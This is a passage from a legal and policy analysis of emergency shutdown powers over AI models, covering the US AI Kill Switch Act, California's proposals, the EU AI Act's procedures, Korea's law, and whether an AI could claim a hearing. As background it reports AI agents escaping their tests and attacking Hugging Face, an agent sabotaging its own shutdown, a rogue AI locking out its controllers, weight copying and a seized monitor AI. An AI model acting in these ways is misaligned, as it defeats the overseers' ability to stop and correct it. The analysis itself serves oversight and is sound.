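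An official order is also useless if the company has no working shutdown mechanism, and nobody can build one during the emergency. Companies have their own reasons to want an off switch, but a company that is racing its competitors may put off the engineering or hesitate to use the switch. It loses revenue for every hour of a shutdown, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. On August 6, Lieu said that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced closed models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

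This is a strong case for the technical duty, which Congress could pass even if it can't agree on who may give the order. The argument supports the emergency power less directly, because the bill's procedure could still be inadequate even if the June procedure was bad.

### The objections

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that by most accounts the system that attacked Hugging Face did what it had been told to do, so the attack raises a legitimate security concern but doesn't justify a mandatory switch. The article also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to a single incident. But the sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack can hardly have inspired the text. Investigators later found that the agents had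 recognized that the attack was outside their task, which weakens Thierer's account.

His better objection is that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately. The company will usually have to act first, as happened in July. An order is useful when the company refuses, misreads the danger or stops only part of the problem, as OpenAI did when it left related models running for several more days.

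Thierer also warns that a federal standard could become a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the rule requires. That could happen, particularly if courts treated compliance as a defence when victims sued. Congress could rule out that defence and let the agency raise the standard every year. Without any standard, though, the company that spends least on shutdown engineering might just as easily gain an advantage over its competitors.

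He is right that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The bill isn't limited to American companies, but a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore an order. If a model abroad could kill everyone, stopping its American equivalent removes only part of the danger, so the United States would also need agreements with other governments. The competitive harm is easier to limit. Keeping an off switch for a hosted model should cost little, and a suspension of a few days is unlikely to decide who leads the industry, though a mistaken order that lasted six months might.

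According to *Reason*, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared that government control of the internet would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The AI bill is narrower, because each company would keep control of its own switch and the government would have no access to the servers. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that there is a real risk of a politically motivated order.

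Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that "who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off, and when it's justified" remain dangerously unclear in lawmakers' plans for kill switches. The Lieu and Moran bill does settle who decides, but it is less clear about what the order shuts off, because one model may run inside hundreds of products and closely related models may share its faults. Their criticism is most convincing on when an order is justified, since the bill would cover a trivial failure in ordinary use but not an alarming test result.

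An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the AI Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the government, and argues that mandated controls would create new systemic weaknesses. It recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. The comparison is imperfect, because the bill doesn't give the government a key. Still, a mechanism that can stop a model used by thousands of businesses would attract attackers, and the bill contains no specific requirement to secure it. Red-teaming and liability are worth having too, but neither stops a system that is already out of control.

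The other article, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its human controllers. A switch that depends on those passwords would fail, which is a reason to put the switch where the AI can't reach it, for instance by letting staff physically disconnect the servers. The agency's rule should require this for the most capable systems.

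### Whether stopping a model is a prior restraint

Thierer also raises the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. If stopping a model counts as preventing speech, the government may need much stronger reasons and better procedure than due process alone requires.

Running a model is not obviously speech. Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a researcher challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption program. The trial court treated his software as speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as distinguishing source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. They think weights are more like object code, since nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one. The U.S. Supreme Court never ruled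 on the question.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, because the person is using the model to express something, but they don't expect courts to give the model speech rights of its own. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. Shutting down a popular model would therefore affect millions of people's protected activity, even if the weights themselves had no protection.

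Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint prohibits publication of private speech, and courts presume it unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission through a defined procedure, and courts allow it more readily. Mark and Scher classify limits on a model's release or API access as administrative. But they were analysing a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards, and an emergency order against a model already in use has far fewer.

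The reason for the order probably matters most. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure had nothing to do with the books, so the First Amendment did not prevent it. An order against an agent that sabotages its own shutdown looks similar, because the government would object to the sabotage and not to the ideas in the agent's answers.

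An order to shut down a model because it explains how to make a pathogen targets content, so it is closer to a classic prior restraint. The government could still win, because a working recipe for a disease that could kill millions is about as direct and irreparable a threat as a judge is likely to see. But that threat justifies blocking the recipe, and the company could ask why the model can't continue harmless work such as writing poems and correcting spreadsheets. The government would need to show that filters couldn't reliably block the recipe while allowing the harmless work.

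In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court required film censors to go to court, prove their case and get a prompt decision, and allowed only a brief restraint in the meantime. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the company has to sue, and the order can last indefinitely. If judges applied *Freedman*, they could strike down an order on procedural grounds even if the danger was real. Congress could greatly reduce that risk by requiring the government to bring its evidence to a judge within five days.

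A small clause in the bill would let the Secretary, after an incident, order a company to suspend a user whom he considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Terms of service often forbid legal speech. The order would have to be proportionate, but an official shouldn't have this power over a critic's account, and the bill would work as well without the clause.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

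California proposed a power that would cover the predicted escape. On November 18 the state released recommendations from an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

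UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan that would let officials order a system stopped, even if no harm had yet occurred, when they had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the system. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force pending judicial review, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. After every order, the emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

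The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The company would usually have a short exchange with the state before the order, since it can't refuse to act until someone has told it what to do. A statute should state how long officials must wait for an answer, which might be a few minutes during an attack.

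| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | A listed incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control |
| Before the order | The Secretary consults two other federal officials | The company has refused to contain the system |
| Challenge | Reconsideration by the Secretary within five days, or an appeals court | Judicial review, with a temporary injunction available |
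| End of the order | No date or condition | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Status in late November 2026 | In committee | Recommendations awaiting legislation |

Evidence for a prediction would come partly from licensed auditors, who would test models throughout training and use and give regulators their unredacted findings. The fairness of a shutdown would then depend heavily on the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors, so that companies don't choose their own. An auditor whose work depends on the state might favor the state, so a developer should be able to have a second auditor repeat the decisive test.

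The shorter reporting deadline would also help. If the June 27 alarm at OpenAI had qualified, the state would have received a report twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Californian plan is fairer than the federal bill because it expressly provides for an injunction and a reason to lift the order. But someone who thinks advanced AI is generally uncontrollable could apply "serious risk of loss of human control" to every frontier model. A statute would have to tie the phrase to evidence about the particular system, such as repeated attempts to copy its weights. It should also specify who has to prove that the danger has passed, and how. Beyond emergencies, the report would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This is a slower decision, so there is time for a hearing first.

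A state order would affect users outside California, and a company would probably argue that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Many of the leading developers are based in the state, which makes an order easier to deliver but doesn't resolve that objection. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

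Newsom's position has changed since 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discussed the veto a few days later. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the copies they controlled, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. It gave no official a general power to order a shutdown, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The November plan's baseline standards for all developers partly answer that objection.

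A proposed California ballot initiative would have created a separate commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission could also have delayed some increases in a system's capabilities and certified independent evaluators. UA.News notes that the state has no such shutdown power today.

### Rival federal bills

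Other federal proposals would intervene earlier to avoid an emergency. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would make developers above a set level of computing power submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An unreleased model has no customers to cut off, so the government could usually hear the developer before deciding. Testing before release would not help with a danger that emerged inside the laboratory or months after release.

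The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had combined the two approaches in a model bill in 2024. The bill, which was never enacted, would have created an agency to license the most advanced AI systems and given it emergency powers to stop dangerous ones.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on September 23. It is also still a proposal. Congress generally doesn't owe each company a hearing before passing a law that applies to all of them. A hearing would matter when the new department decided that a particular model was superintelligent, or close enough to stop. The company would want to contest that finding. The department would face the same problem as the evaluators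 who predicted an escape, because the model might become uncontrollable before anyone could prove the finding correct.

Congress might also limit what California can do. Critics of a bipartisan discussion draft in the House say it "blocks responsible state laws", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the draft, state attorneys general could still seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. A single national procedure would be easier for companies to follow than fifty state ones. But if Congress blocked state shutdown laws before passing one of its own, officials facing a dangerous model would again have to rely on export controls and informal requests.

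## The European Union's power to restrict a model and the right to be heard

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, officials can take a dangerous AI model off the market. The Act puts the European Commission, the Union's executive, in charge of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They allow it to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

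The heaviest duties apply to the most advanced models, which the law classes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must address dangers such as biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not face full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Most frontier models were released after August 2025, but some open-weight models still in use are older.

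### From an information request to a withdrawal

The Commission's AI Office usually starts with an information request. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect or incomplete answer. The AI Act lets the Commission set the deadline, so in an emergency it could ask for an answer within hours.

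If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* requires it to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, before doing so, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the hosting servers. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, which keeps the questions secret. But the provider then has no record of its own to use in contesting a bad result, so the Commission should hand over the decisive transcripts before it relies on them.

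The experts may come from a scientific panel of 60 people who advise the AI Office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). One of the panel's main tasks is to alert the AI Office to possible risks, so the person who raised an alarm could also test whether it was justified. The final rules still allow such appointments, but a provider can submit reasoned concerns about an expert's independence. In an emergency, it would make sense to have one panel member raise the alarm and another check it.

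Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is odd because withdrawal is harsher. A withdrawal must still be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably expect evidence at least as strong as for risk reduction.

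Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $20 billion a year, that is $600 million, or thirty days of the highest daily fine in the American bill. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The fine therefore comes too late to stop a dangerous model and can only deter providers from refusing. The draft had allowed 14 days for the reply, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks.

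Article 93 also contains the Act's closest equivalent to conditions for a model's return. If the provider offers commitments that address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A European settlement would be harder to extend to unrelated promises than Anthropic's was in June, because the article covers only commitments to reduce a systemic risk.

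### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the first of these powers. The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

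On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the agents that had broken out of their tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. The answers arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, four months after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

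The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the companies may still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. That could justify a fine, but withdrawing a model from the market would achieve nothing if it was never on sale. The Commission would have to request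 safer testing instead, and Article 93 requires an evaluation first.

A withdrawal covers only the Union, even for a model on sale. An American provider could comply by blocking customers in Europe, without having to check anyone's nationality. But someone outside Europe could keep using the model to attack a European hospital.

### Ten working days, unless the matter is urgent

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the hearing rights that Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) gives companies whose products the authorities want off the market. Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, tell the company about it without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. The AI Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own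 procedure does not go far enough.

Before imposing the measure, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to comment. It can skip this step if urgency makes it impossible, for reasons of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects. It must then hear the company "as soon as possible thereafter" and promptly review the measure.

This rule is better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the authority must give the company a hearing and a review whether or not the company asks. But the article doesn't define "promptly" in days, and the body that imposed the measure also reviews it.

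Article 18 also mentions no option between ten working days and no prior hearing. If an official can wait a day but not two weeks, the Charter's right to be heard arguably obliges him to hear the provider in whatever time there is. From the text of Article 18 alone, he might wrongly conclude that he need not hear the provider at all.

### Interim measures on a first look at the evidence

In July 2026 the Commission gave itself a faster option in Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation. The article lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement of the Act, meaning the evidence points to a breach unless the provider rebuts it. The article doesn't mention a hearing, an expiry date for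 the measures or conditions for returning the model to the market.

CCIA Europe argued in April that the Commission had no authority to write this rule. It said that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, the finished products, and not the models inside them, and that an implementing regulation can't add a power that the Act lacks. The final text gives this argument some support, because the two provisions it cites as its legal basis concern the arrangements for evaluations and fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a withdrawal, and that an interim order only brings the withdrawal forward. But Article 93 provides for requests, which usually follow a hearing, so this answer may not be sufficient.

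The Gulf drilling case suggests that a provider should make this its first argument in court. It would be safer for the Union's legislature to write the power into the AI Act itself, with a hearing within days and an expiry date.

There are smaller problems too:

- As adopted in 2024, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim orders. The Commission might have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement instead.
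- Read literally, the Commission can use Article 5(3) only *before* it opens proceedings for a fine. Opening a formal case against a company would then remove the emergency option, which can hardly be what the drafters intended.
- A provider may have followed every rule and still have a dangerous model, for instance if users discover an ability that careful testing missed. Without an infringement, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93.

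The missing hearing is probably the easiest gap to fill. The AI Act ranks above the implementing regulation, so Article 94 should apply to interim orders as well, and the provider would get its hearing soon after the order. It might have little information to prepare with, though. The regulation gives access to the Commission's file only after preliminary findings in a fine case, so until then the provider would have only the grounds stated in the order. After those findings, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read even the confidential documents, but they can't discuss them with the provider.

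### Reasons after a surprise, and judges who must stay impartial

The leading European case on acting without warning concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and within days the European Union froze his assets without telling him why. He still had not been given the grounds when the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, ruled in his favour in September 2008. The court held that the Union did not have to warn him before the freeze, since he could have moved the money, but had to tell him the grounds at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, because without them neither he nor a judge could test the decision.

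The court annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi but kept it in force for up to three months so that the Union could fix the procedure. The Commission sent him a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his reply, and froze the assets again. He won again in 2013, when the Court of Justice held that the Union had to back at least one of its reasons with evidence and had not done so.

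The 2008 judgment is of limited help to the Commission, because a hosted model can't disappear overnight like money in an account. The Commission would usually have to justify its haste by showing that waiting a few days would be dangerous. The judgment is more useful to the provider, which could use it to demand reasons specific enough to answer, and evidence once it disputes them. The court's decision to leave the freeze in place temporarily is also a precedent for keeping a badly explained shutdown in force for a time, though the three months the court allowed would be much too long.

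In *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights limited how much procedure a court can skip in an emergency. A man had obtained an injunction from a Maltese court to stop his neighbour from hanging her washing over his courtyard, and the judge who presided on appeal was a close relative of his lawyer. The European Court found a breach of the right to a fair hearing, even though the injunction was only an interim measure. It accepted that in exceptional cases a court may have to decide too quickly to provide every safeguard immediately. But the judge must always be independent and impartial, and the government must show why any other safeguard had to be delayed.

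The Commission isn't a court, so the ruling doesn't prevent it from both investigating a model and ordering it off the market. But the ruling does make review by the first independent judge more important. That judge may have to skip oral argument or rely on a summary of the evidence, but can't defer to the Commission just because the matter is urgent.

### Asking the EU courts to suspend a restriction

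That judge would normally be the president of the General Court in Luxembourg. The provider has about two months to bring an action to annul the measure, which stays in force during the case. To get the model back sooner, it must file a separate application for suspension and show three things:

- it has a serious argument that the measure is unlawful;
- it will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment;
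- its interest in suspension outweighs the public interest in keeping the measure.

In extremely urgent cases, the president can suspend the measure before the Commission has replied, and reconsider once it has. A fully argued decision takes longer. In July 2023 Amazon applied to suspend duties triggered by a Commission decision under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The president suspended one of them in late September, but in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this because the public interest outweighed Amazon's. A provider asking a judge to put a possible bioweapons tool back online would find it much harder to succeed.

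Irreparable harm would also be difficult to prove. EU judges usually treat lost revenue as reparable, since money can make up for it later, unless the company may collapse or permanently lose its place in the market. A frontier provider could argue that it would permanently lose its place, because its rivals release new models every few months. If that argument failed, the judge could refuse to suspend the restriction because lost revenue is reparable, and another court could later refuse damages because the Union pays only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law. An honest mistake about ambiguous test results might not be serious enough.

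Customers are in a worse position. A business that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office about the provider, and the Commission must hear the business before closing a case that its complaint started. But neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation gives the business a right to be heard before the Commission cuts off a model it depends on.

### An invented urgent case

Suppose that on a Monday an independent laboratory sends the AI Office transcripts in which a popular hosted model explains how to make a virus more contagious. The provider's safety documents, which the Commission already has, show no test for this. Two panel experts put the same questions to the model through an ordinary customer account. By Tuesday evening, they have obtained usable instructions in seven out of ten attempts.

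The Commission could follow the ordinary steps or use Article 5(3). The times below are rough estimates, except for the two-week minimum for comments, which the law sets. The first row draws on the 18 days that OpenAI and Anthropic apparently took to answer in November.

| Step | Ordinary route | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|
| Information request and answer | 2–3 weeks | None |
| Study of the answer | 1–4 weeks | None |
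| Board consultation, choice of experts, access to the model | 1–3 weeks | None |
| Tests | 2–6 weeks | 1–2 days |
| Provider's comments | 2–4 weeks | After the order |
| Drafting and approval | 1–2 weeks | 1 day |
| Total before the model leaves the European market | 9–22 weeks | 2–3 days |

The ordinary route is useless here. The Commission could issue the order on Wednesday by the urgent route. It could reach the infringement finding fairly easily because the provider apparently never assessed the risk. The commissioners normally decide together, so they would need to have already authorized one of them to sign urgent orders.

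The Commission could still hear the provider on Tuesday night without delaying anything. It could send the transcripts at 6 p.m. and hold a call at 10 p.m. If the provider's biologists pointed out that the instructions were useless because a step was missing, the Commission might order a filter instead of a withdrawal.

A proper hearing within a week or two of a Wednesday order seems realistic. If the provider then shows that a new filter blocks the dangerous answers, including answers to questions that weren't used to develop it, the Commission could make the filter a binding commitment and let the model return about three weeks after the order. A judge in Luxembourg might not have ruled by then on the provider's application to suspend the order. That application would matter most if the Commission refused to hold the hearing, or kept the model off the market after the provider had fixed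 it.

If an attack were already under way, even two days would be too long to wait, and the Commission should act on the first credible report. It could legally do so if Article 5(3) survives a court challenge. Its experience in 2026 suggests that it would be more likely to lack information than legal power, since it was still learning about incidents from newspapers three months after its powers took effect.

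### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has a more direct power on paper. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or bodies, even if the agency hasn't found that anyone broke a rule. The request can go to whoever develops or uses the technology or provides the service, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to.

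Perez is sceptical of laws that treat stopping as a feature of the technology, citing the Korean provision as one example. Such laws rarely define a safe state or specify how to deal with a system that resists. In an emergency, a provider that thought the agency had misread a test could claim a good reason under the Korean provision and keep the model running, and the provision names nobody to decide within hours who is right. It might also not apply to an agent that had escaped its operators' control but was not yet physically threatening anyone.

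Still, the Korean article covers some users that the European rules miss. A Korean agency could ask a hospital or bank that runs its own copy of a model to switch it off, while an order under Article 93 or Article 5(3) goes only to the provider. This is an advantage for restricting open-weight models, at least when the agency can identify who is running them.

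## Whether an AI system could itself claim a hearing

Providers, and sometimes their customers, can challenge an emergency shutdown in court, but an AI system can't, because in law it is its provider's property and the Fifth Amendment protects only persons. The provider can bring a claim for its own losses, but nobody can bring one on the model's behalf. American judges have made the same distinction in copyright law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought copyright in a picture that he said his software had made by itself. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case, leaving in place a ruling that a copyrighted work must come from a human being, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In two new court cases, judges find that AI does not have human intelligence* (2026).

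At a 2003 International Bar Association conference in San Francisco, lawyers held a mock trial over the shutdown of a fictional intelligent computer, BINA48. *AI Sues for Its Life in Mock Trial*, tuba_dude's summary for the website Slashdot, describes how the lawyer Martine Rothblatt asked for an injunction to stop a company from disconnecting the computer. Joseph McMenamin, who played the judge, refused because he thought only a legislature could give a computer standing, the right to bring a case (quoted in Natale 2007). Lawyers argued the case again before two mock judges in December 2005 (Fonseca-Klein 2006). One of the judges, Anthony Dutton, would have granted the injunction but let the company ask for a temporary shut-off if BINA48 broke the law or deliberately harmed the company's business. A real judge today would probably rule as McMenamin did.

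Several American legislatures have since ruled out legal personhood for AI. North Dakota banned it in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Since May 2024, Utah has forbidden any governmental entity to grant or recognize it (ETO AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024). Tennessee decided in April 2026 that "person" in its state code does not include AI (FastDemocracy bill tracker). An Ohio bill would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

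Some of these laws have little to do with AI. Utah's list of things that can't be persons also includes land, plants and the weather. A Washington State legislator copied it into a bill after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, and in most states that used the list nobody debated AI consciousness as a separate question (The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026)). State laws can't settle who counts as a person under the federal Constitution, so a federal court might still have to decide that.

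### The argument for an off-switch

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that an AI system could have rights and the government could still shut it down in an emergency. They don't think any current system is a person, and they accept that a ban on building such systems may be the better plan. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway. Both work at the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, whose directors opposed the Ohio bill in News From The States, so they have taken a side in this debate. Their argument has five steps:

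1. Some future AI systems may qualify as natural persons, as humans do.
2. Such a system would have a fundamental right to continue existing.
3. Suspending it doesn't violate that right if someone preserves its weights and its state, meaning its memory and whatever it was in the middle of doing. Suspension only restricts its liberty.
4. The law already lets governments restrict a dangerous person's liberty, if the procedure is fair and no milder measure would work.
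5. The government may therefore require an off-switch that suspends the system, but it would have great difficulty justifying a kill switch that deletes it.

Alexander and Simon limit the first step to natural persons because the state creates corporations and can dissolve them. For the same reason, they see no off-switch problem for an AI that is merely a corporation. That seems too quick, since Ralls was a corporation and still won a right to notice and a chance to reply. An AI that ran its own company might get a hearing through the company long before anyone recognized it as a natural person.

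To be a natural person, a system might have to reason, govern itself, keep one identity over time, perhaps be conscious, and reliably act morally and keep promises. A system dangerous enough to stop may fail the moral requirement. Alexander and Simon accept that a system nobody can align would probably not qualify as a person, so it would have no right that could count against shutting it down. But then the government's lawyers could argue in every case that the dangerous behaviour proves the system was never a person. A state that wanted to recognize AI persons would need to decide each system's status before any emergency arose, while officials had less reason to bias the decision.

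The right to continued existence is a working hypothesis, which Alexander and Simon derive mainly from a person's lasting identity. That makes it hard to apply to today's language models, because one set of weights runs as a huge number of short-lived copies. If the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack had been persons, it isn't clear whether a court would have had one person before it, two (one for each underlying model), or 1,200. Alexander and Simon think a robot would be easier to identify if it had its own memory and processor and couldn't be backed up. But such a robot would survive a suspension only if that single machine survived in storage.

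The third step matters most, and it requires more than companies now do. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which Alexander and Simon cite as proof that preservation is affordable. But the weights don't include what a particular agent has learned on the job. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company keep a stopped system's weights and operating records, but that might not be enough to restore an agent with years of memories. If such an agent were a person, the shutdown order would have to require the company to keep a copy of its full state.

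### The hearing they propose

Alexander and Simon's procedure begins with suspension. A specialized AI without personhood would monitor the AI persons and suspend any that showed published signs of danger. They suggest using the research organization LawZero's Scientist AI, a design with little ability to pursue its own goals. Each AI person would also promise to report any dangerous goals it noticed in itself.

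A suspended system can't speak, so it would name a human or AI representative in advance, and the government would list the representative in a database. A board of humans and AI persons would hear the representative and decide whether to restore the system. The system could appeal. If it stayed off, the board would review the case at fixed intervals, and the government might have to show before each extension that no new technique could fix the system without harming its autonomy. Serious harm would lead to a full trial with a higher burden of proof. A conviction could lead to deletion, which Alexander and Simon would treat as a death penalty.

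They give no deadlines, and the decisions about horse trainers and bankers suggest that a court would want some. The first hearing could come within five days, as it does when a mine is closed. It would also be safer to require a human official to confirm the suspension within a day, because a monitoring AI that can switch off every other AI person is an obvious target. A dangerous system that took control of the monitor could disable the systems defending against it.

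The representative would have much the same problem as a special advocate in a secret-evidence case, who can't ask the client about the accusation. Alexander and Simon would let the system take part from a secure virtual environment where possible. It could then explain why it had copied a file, and engineers could check the answer against the logs. Its statements about itself would be weaker evidence. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, points out that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that treats their moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of that uncertainty prove nothing. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, a competitor, but the point is sound. A system's plea to stay on might likewise only reflect its training. If the system were very persuasive, the board would be wise to take its answers in writing.

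### Civil commitment and quarantine

Alexander and Simon model this on civil commitment, in which a court confines someone who is mentally ill and dangerous but hasn't necessarily committed a crime. In the leading case on proof, *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence of illness and danger before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. This standard is higher than in an ordinary civil case but lower than in a criminal one. The justices thought psychiatric predictions were too uncertain for the state ever to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Predictions about AI are at least as uncertain, so the comparison is useful.

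It is less useful for deciding how sure a board must be to keep a system off. People sometimes take clear and convincing evidence to mean a probability of around 75%, and even the ordinary civil standard is too strict for a predicted catastrophe. The board could instead apply the clear and convincing standard to a past event, such as whether the system sabotaged a shutdown.

A patient whom a hospital releases by mistake can hurt a few people, and the police can usually find him. An AI system restored by mistake might copy itself to thousands of machines before anyone noticed, and it might kill everyone. Alexander and Simon admit that a "modicum of risk" would remain with each troublesome system that the board restored. If the board restored a thousand of them, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

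Quarantine is fast, since health officials can often isolate someone before a hearing. Alexander and Simon cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) as authority for it, though that case was about a man fined five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccination. A more important problem with the comparison is that a quarantine normally ends by itself, because after a few weeks the person has either fallen ill or turned out to be healthy, whereas a suspended AI system remains just as dangerous however long the suspension lasts.

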